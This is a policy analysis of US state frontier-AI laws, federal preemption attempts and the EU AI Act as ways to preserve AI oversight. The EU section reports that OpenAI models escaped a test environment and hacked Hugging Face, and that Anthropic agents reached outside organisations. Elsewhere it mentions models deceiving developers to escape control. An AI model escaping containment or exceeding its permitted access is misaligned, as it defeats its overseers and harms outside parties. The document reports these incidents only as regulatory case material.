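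State law can therefore keep some oversight, and a workable design for it, in place while federal policy swings. But Congress can preempt state laws, meaning override them with federal law, and the White House and its allies have repeatedly sought such preemption since May 2025.

### Why a state law can outlast a change of president

A president cannot repeal a state law or fire the state attorney general who enforces it. Opponents of California's rules have to persuade the state's legislature and governor, who answer to different voters than the president does. Control of state governments changes too, and Gavin Newsom, who signed the 2025 law after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, leaves office in January 2027. But the states rarely all shift in the same direction at once.

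State rules also reach beyond state borders when a company finds it cheaper to apply one standard everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after the influence of the state's car emissions limits on the rest of the country. The effect should be strong for frontier models, since nobody will train a separate one for California, and anyone can read a safety document posted online. EU rules also bind many of the same firms. The effect is weaker for features that a company can switch off locally. Illinois has a strict law on face scans, and in 2018 Google withheld a tool there that matched selfies to paintings.

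Car regulation also shows how the buffer can fail. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own vehicle standards, so California has relied on federal permission to set its own. Congress cancelled several of those permissions in 2025 by simple majority. States don't need permission to regulate AI, so Congress would have to pass a new law to stop them.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

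California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their models' weights. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on its risks and intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic dangers.

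New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The version legislators passed in June would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. In spring 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which adds compulsory outside audits. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows few other differences between the three states' measures.

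| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in mid-2026 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes |

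Only California's law has been in force long enough to have a record, and that record is limited. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law. No penalty was apparent by December 2026. The apparent lack of penalties could mean that companies are complying, or that the law requires so little that it is hard to break.

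SB 53 also replaces only part of the reporting duty in Biden's order. California gets a public document about a company's general approach, a report at release and notice of accidents, but not the same advance warning of what a company is about to train.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It required companies that make or use AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans or medical care to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it did not address catastrophic risk. Companies had to assess a system's likely effects, tell people when it helped decide their case, and let them appeal. The governor, Jared Polis, signed the law but publicly asked legislators to change it before it took effect.

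The law was originally due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in spring 2025, and that August they postponed it to the end of June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May the legislature replaced it with SB 189, which takes effect in January 2027. Bullock calls the new requirements less onerous and more business-friendly. SB 189 drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments, but it still requires that people be told about automated decisions and be able to ask for a human to review them.

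The original law never took effect, which suggests that state statutes aren't safe just because a president can't revoke them. A law that takes effect two years after it passes gives companies two years to lobby against it before anyone has benefited, so it gains opponents before defenders, much as the Medicare surtax of 1988 did.

Federal pressure explains only part of Colorado's retreat. The Justice Department's intervention made the law harder to defend, but Polis had wanted changes from the start, and the postponement came months before the White House began its campaign against individual state laws. California's and New York's laws have survived so far, perhaps because they affect a handful of very large developers, whereas Colorado's covered thousands of ordinary employers, landlords and lenders.

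### From a ten-year moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing most laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to deploy. Bullock describes the federal replacement as "essentially nothing". Senators discussed shortening the moratorium to five years, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill.

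Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the vote margin suggests. A compromise between two Republican senators had just collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. Within months, Republican leaders were trying again to pass a moratorium.

Republicans next turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump urged them to include preemption, but they dropped it in early December 2025. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called the proposal controversial and thought both sides were "kind of dug in". The article also cites a Forbes estimate that the two sides were fighting a $150 million lobbying war.

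On 11 December Trump signed an executive order meant to achieve some of the same result without Congress. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state rules under their existing powers. The order singled out Colorado's law for criticism.

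An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. An agency can override state law by regulation when Congress has given it power over the subject, but Congress has given neither regulator clear power over AI models. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has contested every federal preemption move since the order, goes a little too far in arguing that no agency can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

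Lawsuits may also fail to overturn a state AI law when no federal statute conflicts with it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Courts would give much the same answer to an AI developer who argued that California was regulating the whole country. The developer might do better arguing that forcing it to publish its views on risk violates its right to free speech.

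The order's threats may have been more effective than its legal theories. A governor who fears losing broadband money can weaken a bill without a lawsuit, and there is no way to count any bills that legislators decided not to introduce. Still, Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump signed the order, and Illinois passed its law the following spring.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. It recommended overriding burdensome state AI laws and barring states from regulating AI development, while leaving alone their general laws on fraud and child protection. It also recommended against creating a new federal body to make rules for AI. This would have removed the state duties on catastrophic risk and replaced them with very little.

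### The Great American AI Act as a trade

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat willing to accept some preemption. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos. They released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. A discussion draft is open for comment and is not yet a bill.

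Obernolte got a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and in return Trahan got a federal system of oversight. The draft would write the US centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for it. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, puts the centre's current appropriation at $15 million, while the 2026 funding law allowed it up to $10 million. The draft would also let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

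Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, as in California, and report serious incidents to the centre. They would also have to hire auditors licensed by the centre to check every six months whether their precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules alongside the Justice Department, so that, in the words of Trahan's office, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

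On paper, this is more oversight than any state provides, although the Future of Privacy Forum found some gaps. The draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Its definition of an incident also left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control, which the state laws include. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

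The bill was meant to build oversight, but it contained a version of reversal asymmetry. State laws would have become unenforceable as soon as it took effect, while the federal oversight offered in exchange would have taken longer to set up. That oversight needed a director, new staff, regulations and a profession of licensed auditors, and the first audits were not due for a year. Congress would also have had to appropriate money for it separately every year, so a later Congress could have left the centre at $10 million while the ban on state laws stayed in force.

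### Bullock's objection

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced only the state laws on those subjects. In his view, the draft blocked far more than that.

He traces the problem to the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption law uses and no court has therefore interpreted. Trahan's office expected the draft to take over the three frontier laws and to override California's law on training data summaries and part of its law on watermarks. Bullock thinks courts would consider a law's practical effect as well as its wording. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding to its rules on how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat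 from animals that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, reasoning that a sales ban has the same effect as an order to the slaughterhouse.

By the same logic, the draft would override a state rule on selling chatbots if a company could obey it only by retraining the model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of Texas's AI law, including its ban on developing systems intended to produce child abuse material. It would also have overridden Colorado's replacement law and California's privacy rules on automated decisions. It might or might not have overridden state laws on child safety in chatbots. He thinks it was politically foolish to override laws with such strong public support in a bill that offered nothing on the subject.

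Bullock worried more about laws that do not exist yet. State legislators meant the first frontier laws as a foundation, and he expects them to pass stronger ones as the risks become harder to deny. A ban lasting through 2029 would stop them in the years when AI may change most. Congress finds AI laws much harder to pass than states do, so it might leave its 2026 rules unchanged during that period. At the rate METR estimated in November, AI time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, would double ten times in three years.

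A temporary ban would do less lasting damage to existing state laws than a permanent one, because an overridden law usually stays on the books and officials can enforce it again when the ban expires. States would still lose three years of experience and any staff they reassigned in the meantime.

### The narrower bill that followed

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill drops most of the subjects the draft covered and puts a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of frontier oversight. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists no funding for the US centre, which Obernolte had put in a separate bill in June.

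States could no longer impose duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party audits of how developers handle those risks, or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, and apply laws that do not target AI developers. This is close to the one-to-one swap that Bullock wanted. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Lori Trahan's office, he called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted some flaws fixed. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft's preemption, now supports the bill, according to Trahan's office.

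The revision also restored deceptive models to the definition of an incident. It added a power, found in no state law, for the Commerce secretary to suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one at most 90, unless the secretary made a new finding to renew it. These orders would become the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on that ground. If such a law had covered the Fable 5 order, Anthropic would have had a written explanation and a hearing in June.

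But the three-year limit is gone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would restrict states permanently, and that preemption would start immediately while a market of auditors would take years to develop. The bill gives Commerce 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors, which looks optimistic given how slowly the department produced its draft reporting rule under Biden.

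AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which is the simplest fix. If preemption began only once the first licensed auditors had started work, an administration that delayed the federal system would also prolong the state laws it wanted to remove.

The bill's text, published by Lori Trahan's office (2026), has some less visible weaknesses. It bars states from enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. "New" could be read as exempting laws already in force, although the official summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, including those under state law, over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. An injured person would have to prove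 wilful misconduct, which removes one of the few incentives for verifiers to be careful.

State attorneys general keep a role, but a hostile administration could shrink it. In the section on the largest developers, states opt in under regulations the under secretary has yet to write. If the US attorney general sues a company that a state has already sued over the same violation, the state's case stops while the federal one proceeds. A binding federal settlement, even a lenient one, could end the matter. If Commerce licensed no verifiers, the states would have no assessments to enforce.

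The table leaves out the separate bills on the centre.

| Attempt | State laws affected | Duration | Federal rules in return | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI | Ten years, then five proposed | Almost none | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defence bill, 2025 | State AI laws broadly | Never settled | None agreed | Republican leaders dropped it |
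| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration considers onerous | Until a president revokes it | None compulsory | Lawsuits and funding threats |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Burdensome AI laws and all rules on development | No end date | No new regulator | Recommendation only |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Three years | Audits, reporting, a statutory centre | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
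| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic risk | No end date | Audits, reporting, emergency orders | Has not become law |

Over about a year, supporters of preemption moved from offering nothing in return to offering more regulation than any state had passed. Mythos contributed to this change, and so did the state laws, because a company facing three sets of rules, with more on the way, has a reason to accept a single federal set. Without the state laws, Obernolte would have had much less to ask Trahan for.

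### The case for one national standard

Supporters of a national standard argue that developers sell the same model in every state, and that a few state legislatures should not set rules for a whole country that did not elect them. Small companies also find it harder than large ones to follow dozens of different laws. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement released by Jay Obernolte's office that he preferred its uniform standards to fifty different sets of state rules. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for applying only to the few companies at the frontier of AI.

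Thirty-eight states adopted more than 100 AI laws in the first half of 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by Built In. But this patchwork is thinnest in the area the FRONTIER Act covers. The three frontier laws are near copies, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet nearly all of their ordinary deadlines. They also put most of their duties on companies that can easily afford lawyers. The bill would leave in place most of the laws that trouble smaller firms.

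A better argument for a federal standard is that it could do what states can't. Bullock points out that the Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to write rules for its auditors, so the system depends on phrases such as "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field that has hardly any. New York's act gives its financial regulator some rulemaking power, but he doubts that a state banking agency could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. But a federal standard doesn't require states to stop regulating AI. In many areas, such as wages, federal law sets a minimum and lets states go further.

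### How much the buffer can hold

States are good at preserving duties that take little expertise to enforce. A state lawyer can check whether a company published a framework and sue if it missed a reporting deadline. Three states agreed on most of a system of such duties in less than a year, while Congress passed nothing comparable.

State laws are poor substitutes for a testing body. No state appears to have a laboratory like the US centre's, and state officials generally cannot see the classified information needed to judge whether a model would help build a nuclear weapon. If the federal government stopped testing, California would still receive the developers' descriptions of their own tests but could not check them. SB 53 also gives the state no power to take a dangerous model off the market. Of the four things an oversight body depends on, states can preserve legal authority but very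 little of the staff and expertise.

Preemption without a federal replacement would remove even that. A single vote for a moratorium like the 2025 one would have made a large share of those 100 laws unenforceable, along with the state AI laws passed before and since. The figure of 100 overstates the loss, because some of the laws only set up studies or govern a state's own use of AI, but Congress would have to pass another law to restore the rest.

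A federal ban on state AI laws is the clearest way alternating governments could produce a deregulatory ratchet, since a later government might lack the votes to repeal it. The proposed 2025 moratorium passed one chamber of Congress but not the other. So far, the difficulty of passing any statute has protected the state laws.

### After the midterms

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven federal bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 expires with the old Congress, and its sponsors have to start again.

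Democrats won both chambers in November. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That figure combines worry about dangerous models with anger over electricity bills, so it isn't a mandate for audits. Still, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Democrats as believing that the speed of AI development demands action.

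AI is now an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. In a letter released on 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for a "day-one plan", including support for outside evaluators and perhaps a ban on AI systems that improve themselves (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied by proposing compulsory independent evaluation of leading companies and liability for the harm their products cause (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

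Hickenlooper thought Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. That would be enough to keep a bare moratorium off the agenda, but four short of the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump could veto whatever passes. A federal law before 2029 therefore probably requires a bargain like the one Obernolte and Trahan struck, though Democrats could now ask for more. If the parties can't agree, the state laws stay in force, and the RAISE Act begins to apply on 1 January, two days before the new Congress takes over.

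## The EU AI Act as an outside anchor

No American government can repeal the European Union's AI Act, whereas Congress could override California's AI law with a single act. Since August 2025 the EU Act has imposed duties on developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, including the large American developers. If they follow the European rules everywhere they operate, Americans would keep some protection even after a president revokes the domestic rules.

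### How European rules reach American companies

A foreign company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow EU rules. It can make one version of its product for Europe and another for everyone else, or a single version that follows EU rules everywhere. When making two versions would cost more than complying everywhere, the company applies the European rule worldwide, and no other government has to agree. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book. It is a larger version of Vogel's California effect. Bradford also describes a second way EU rules spread, in which other legislatures copy them, often because companies that already comply want their domestic rivals to bear the same cost.

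The EU's privacy law of 2018, the GDPR, only partly worked this way. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which put them beyond the law's protection.

Bradford lists five conditions for the effect. The market must be large enough that companies will accept strict rules to stay in it. The government needs the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. And it must be impractical for companies to vary their products or conduct by region.

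The EU has about 450 million mostly prosperous consumers. No leading American developer has left that market, but some have held products back. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulators. Meta gave such models away, so it had less revenue to lose than a company that sells subscriptions.

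The EU's duties on frontier models go well beyond US federal law, though some American state laws now cover similar ground. The EU's capacity to enforce these duties is more doubtful. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Developers cannot escape the Act by moving their offices or data centres if they still serve European customers, because it applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains.

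Frontier models meet the last condition only in part. Training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so developers won't train a separate model for Europe. They also have little reason to test the same model twice or to protect the European copy of its weights better than the American one. But most frontier models run on the developer's own servers, so the developer can easily release a model later in Europe, switch off a feature there or add a filter for European users. The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for rules about how developers train, test and secure a model, and weak for rules about what users see.

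### What the Act requires of model developers

All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as OPI, the Greek copyright agency, explains. They must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build products on their models.

The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the risks they find. Biden's order had no equivalent duty to reduce risks. The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Most of the heavier duties concern testing and security, where the Brussels effect should be strongest.

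In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that spells out how to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company that refuses the code must still meet the same legal duties in another way.

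The duties began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not investigate breaches, order changes or impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, access models for testing and require developers to reduce risks. It can fine a company €15 million or 3 percent of its global annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, called the approach before 2 August 2026 "very cooperative". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

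By then it had a serious case to look into. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's agents also reached outside organisations that summer (Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI had signed a code that calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

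The Commission has responded gradually. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Formal cases could open in December, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), though Faisal notes that the decision may slip into January.

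Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research and testing of a model before its release, and the agents escaped during tests. But the developer of a model with systemic risk has to manage that risk throughout the model's life, and some of what it learns in testing concerns models already on sale. A case would be the best test so far of whether the Act works as an outside anchor. If the Commission made OpenAI contain its test agents more securely, the change would happen in OpenAI's own laboratories, so Americans would benefit as much as Europeans.

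### Have companies changed their conduct outside Europe?

Developers now do many of the things that the AI Act requires, but most of them started before it required them to. Their policies on catastrophic risks would probably exist without the Act. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. Meta published one in February 2025 and later refused to sign the EU code.

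Better evidence would be a practice that companies had resisted, that began after the EU required it, and that no American law required. The summary of training content comes closest. Developers had become more secretive about their data, and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave almost no details of it. The EU requirement took effect in August 2025, but a California law has required a similar summary since January 2026. In the five months between, the Commission could not yet punish developers who failed to publish a summary, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even a clear change in what companies publish about their data would therefore be hard to credit to the EU alone.

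Labels on AI-generated content have the same problem. Since August 2026 the Act has required developers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on how to do this. One of them, OpenAI, has extended its invisible marks to audio, Yicai reported. But OpenAI had been labelling its images since early 2024, and California has passed its own labelling law.

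So there is little proof that the Act has made American developers adopt new practices at home. It may still act as an anchor by stopping them from abandoning practices they already have. Voluntary policies can weaken under competition. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. A company that has signed the EU code must give the AI Office any new version of its framework, and it risks a fine if that version no longer meets the Act's requirements. It could in theory keep a weaker framework for the United States, but it would then have to run two sets of tests on the same model.

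Most of the information the Act produces goes to European officials, however. Under the code, developers send detailed reports on their models to the AI Office, which must keep trade secrets confidential. If the US government stopped testing models, the European rules would preserve some of the developers' habits, but they would not keep American testers in their jobs or give them access to the reports.

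### Hard to repeal, easier to postpone

The AI Act can be repealed or amended only if the European Commission proposes the change and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approve it. Approval in the Council normally requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. These countries hold elections at different times, so a change of government in one of them makes little difference. Opponents of the Act would have to win elections in much of Europe to repeal it.

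The EU nevertheless changed the Act before much of it had taken effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus, which Parliament and the Council passed. It was published on 24 July 2026, "at the very last minute" according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, and entered into force six days before the duties on many high-risk systems were due to begin.

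| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

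Stand-alone high-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The original Act gave companies two years to prepare, and the amendments gave them another 16 months. A job applicant rejected by a hiring algorithm in early 2027 will therefore not have the protection that the 2024 text would have provided by then.

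The EU took over three years to turn the Commission's first draft of the Act into law, but only about eight months to postpone part of it. The comparison is a little unfair because moving a date is much simpler than writing a law. But it shows that a rule can be faster to undo than to make even when the formal procedure is the same for both. Opponents of a duty that has not yet taken effect can ask for more time instead of repeal, and that request is easier to defend when preparations really are late.

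The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. National governments were also late. According to a parliamentary briefing cited by Yicai, only eight had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be the contact point for enforcement, though the deadline was the previous August. The Commission first proposed linking the new start date to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest possible date, as Lawfare explained. The final text dropped the link and used the latest date.

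A fixed date is clearer for companies, but each month of delay adds to the number of high-risk systems exempt from the Act's duties. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. Public authorities' systems must comply eventually, but a private employer could keep using a hiring tool from 2027 for years. A second postponement would exempt more systems. This is a small example of the ratchet claim, because restoring the original schedule later would not bring those systems back under the law.

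The omnibus also strengthened parts of the Act. It gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new ban on sexual images brings the number of prohibited practices to nine, by the count in the European Commission's *AI Act*. The omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models, which had already started. By the time the Commission proposed its amendments, the large developers had written their documents and most had signed the code, so they had less to gain from a pause than an employer that had not begun to prepare.

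Delay has therefore weakened the Act mainly where nobody was yet complying with it. Colorado postponed its AI law and then replaced it with a weaker one. It will become clearer during 2027 whether the EU will do the same. The Commission is still preparing. Uuk reports that it is taking comments until January on a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect people's rights. But European officials were also preparing for the August 2026 deadline until they postponed it.

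Even after a duty takes effect, its enforcement depends on the Commission's willingness to use its powers. The Commission can decline to open a case, accept a promise or ask for more information, much as an American agency can decline to enforce a rule. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, joined several campaign groups in an open letter asking EU leaders for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also wanted the EU to check what developers declare about their own models.

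### Pressure from Washington

American governments have a reason to attack European rules because those rules bind American companies. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Commerce Secretary Lutnick visited Brussels in November and linked lower tariffs on European steel to softer digital rules.

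American pressure does not seem to have been the main cause of the omnibus, even though the Commission proposed it just five days before Lutnick spoke. European businesses also wanted a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The US government had objected to the code for general-purpose models, which mostly affects American developers, but the EU kept that part on schedule. It
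postponed the duties that worried thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers.

American pressure may have done more to make the Commission cautious. An official deciding whether to fine OpenAI has to consider what Trump might do to European carmakers in return. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how much this matters, but the first cases will give some indication. That pressure may also ease as American politics changes. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, reports that EU leaders renewed their push for a global agreement on AI after Trump's party lost Congress in November, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity in working with the new majority. If the EU becomes bolder when an American president is weak, its rules will partly follow American politics and be less useful as an anchor.

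### Waiting for Mythos

Europe's attempt to test Anthropic's Mythos shows a different limit, which is that access to a US model may depend on the US government. When the model appeared in April 2026, European governments wanted to know what it could do to their networks, and in late May Commission officials flew to San Francisco to ask for access. A person familiar with the talks said any decision would probably need US government approval, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic considered US clearance a precondition, and that US officials had already blocked some of its attempts to give more organisations access. According to PPC Land's account of CNBC's reporting, people who spoke to CNBC said the US government opposed sharing the model widely with other governments because it wanted to keep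 its lead in AI.

Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model at the start of June. The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements in Europe (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*), so not all of the delay came from Washington. The June export controls then cut ENISA off, while some early American testers, including Cisco, kept a preview version (Constantin (2026), *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews (2026), *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, raised the matter with both the Trump administration and Anthropic (PYMNTS, *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*).

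The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). The confirmation came about three months after the offer and five months after Anthropic first showed the model. ENISA still did not have the newer version, 5.1.

IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier as saying in the spring that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. Access came 39 days after the powers took effect, so the powers may have helped. But OpenAI had opened one of its cybersecurity models to the Commission in May, before anyone could compel it. And the British institute, which has no power to compel a developer, was also without Mythos 5.1 in September, according to an insider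 quoted in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. This suggests European law made little difference to who got the newest model.

The Act's powers are weakest in a case like this. They cover models on the EU market, and a developer that sells a model only to approved American organisations can argue that the model isn't on that market. If the US Commerce Department forbids exporting the model, a developer that receives a European order to hand it over would have to choose between a fine in Europe and criminal penalties at home, and would almost certainly obey its own government.

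The EU AI Act therefore counters American deregulation better than it counters export restrictions. Developers who sell in Europe still have to follow the EU's safety rules if a president removes the American ones, but European officials have little to regulate and nothing to test if a president stops a model from leaving the country. They also can't replace the US centre if a later government closes it, because their access to the most dangerous models depends partly on that government.

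### Rules that Americans did not vote for

The objection to relying on Brussels is that Americans have no say there. If they elect a president to loosen AI rules, their own companies might still follow strict ones written by legislators they cannot remove. The EU AI Act is useful to supporters of oversight because American voters can't change it, so those supporters can't easily claim that relying on it is also democratic.

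Defenders of the EU reply that it only sets conditions for selling to Europeans, who elected its legislators. A developer that dislikes the conditions can leave, offer Europeans a different product or lobby in Brussels. The United States uses its own market and technology in a similar way, and nobody in Europe voted for the export controls that switched off Fable 5 in June. Congress can still pass stricter or looser rules for models sold to Americans.

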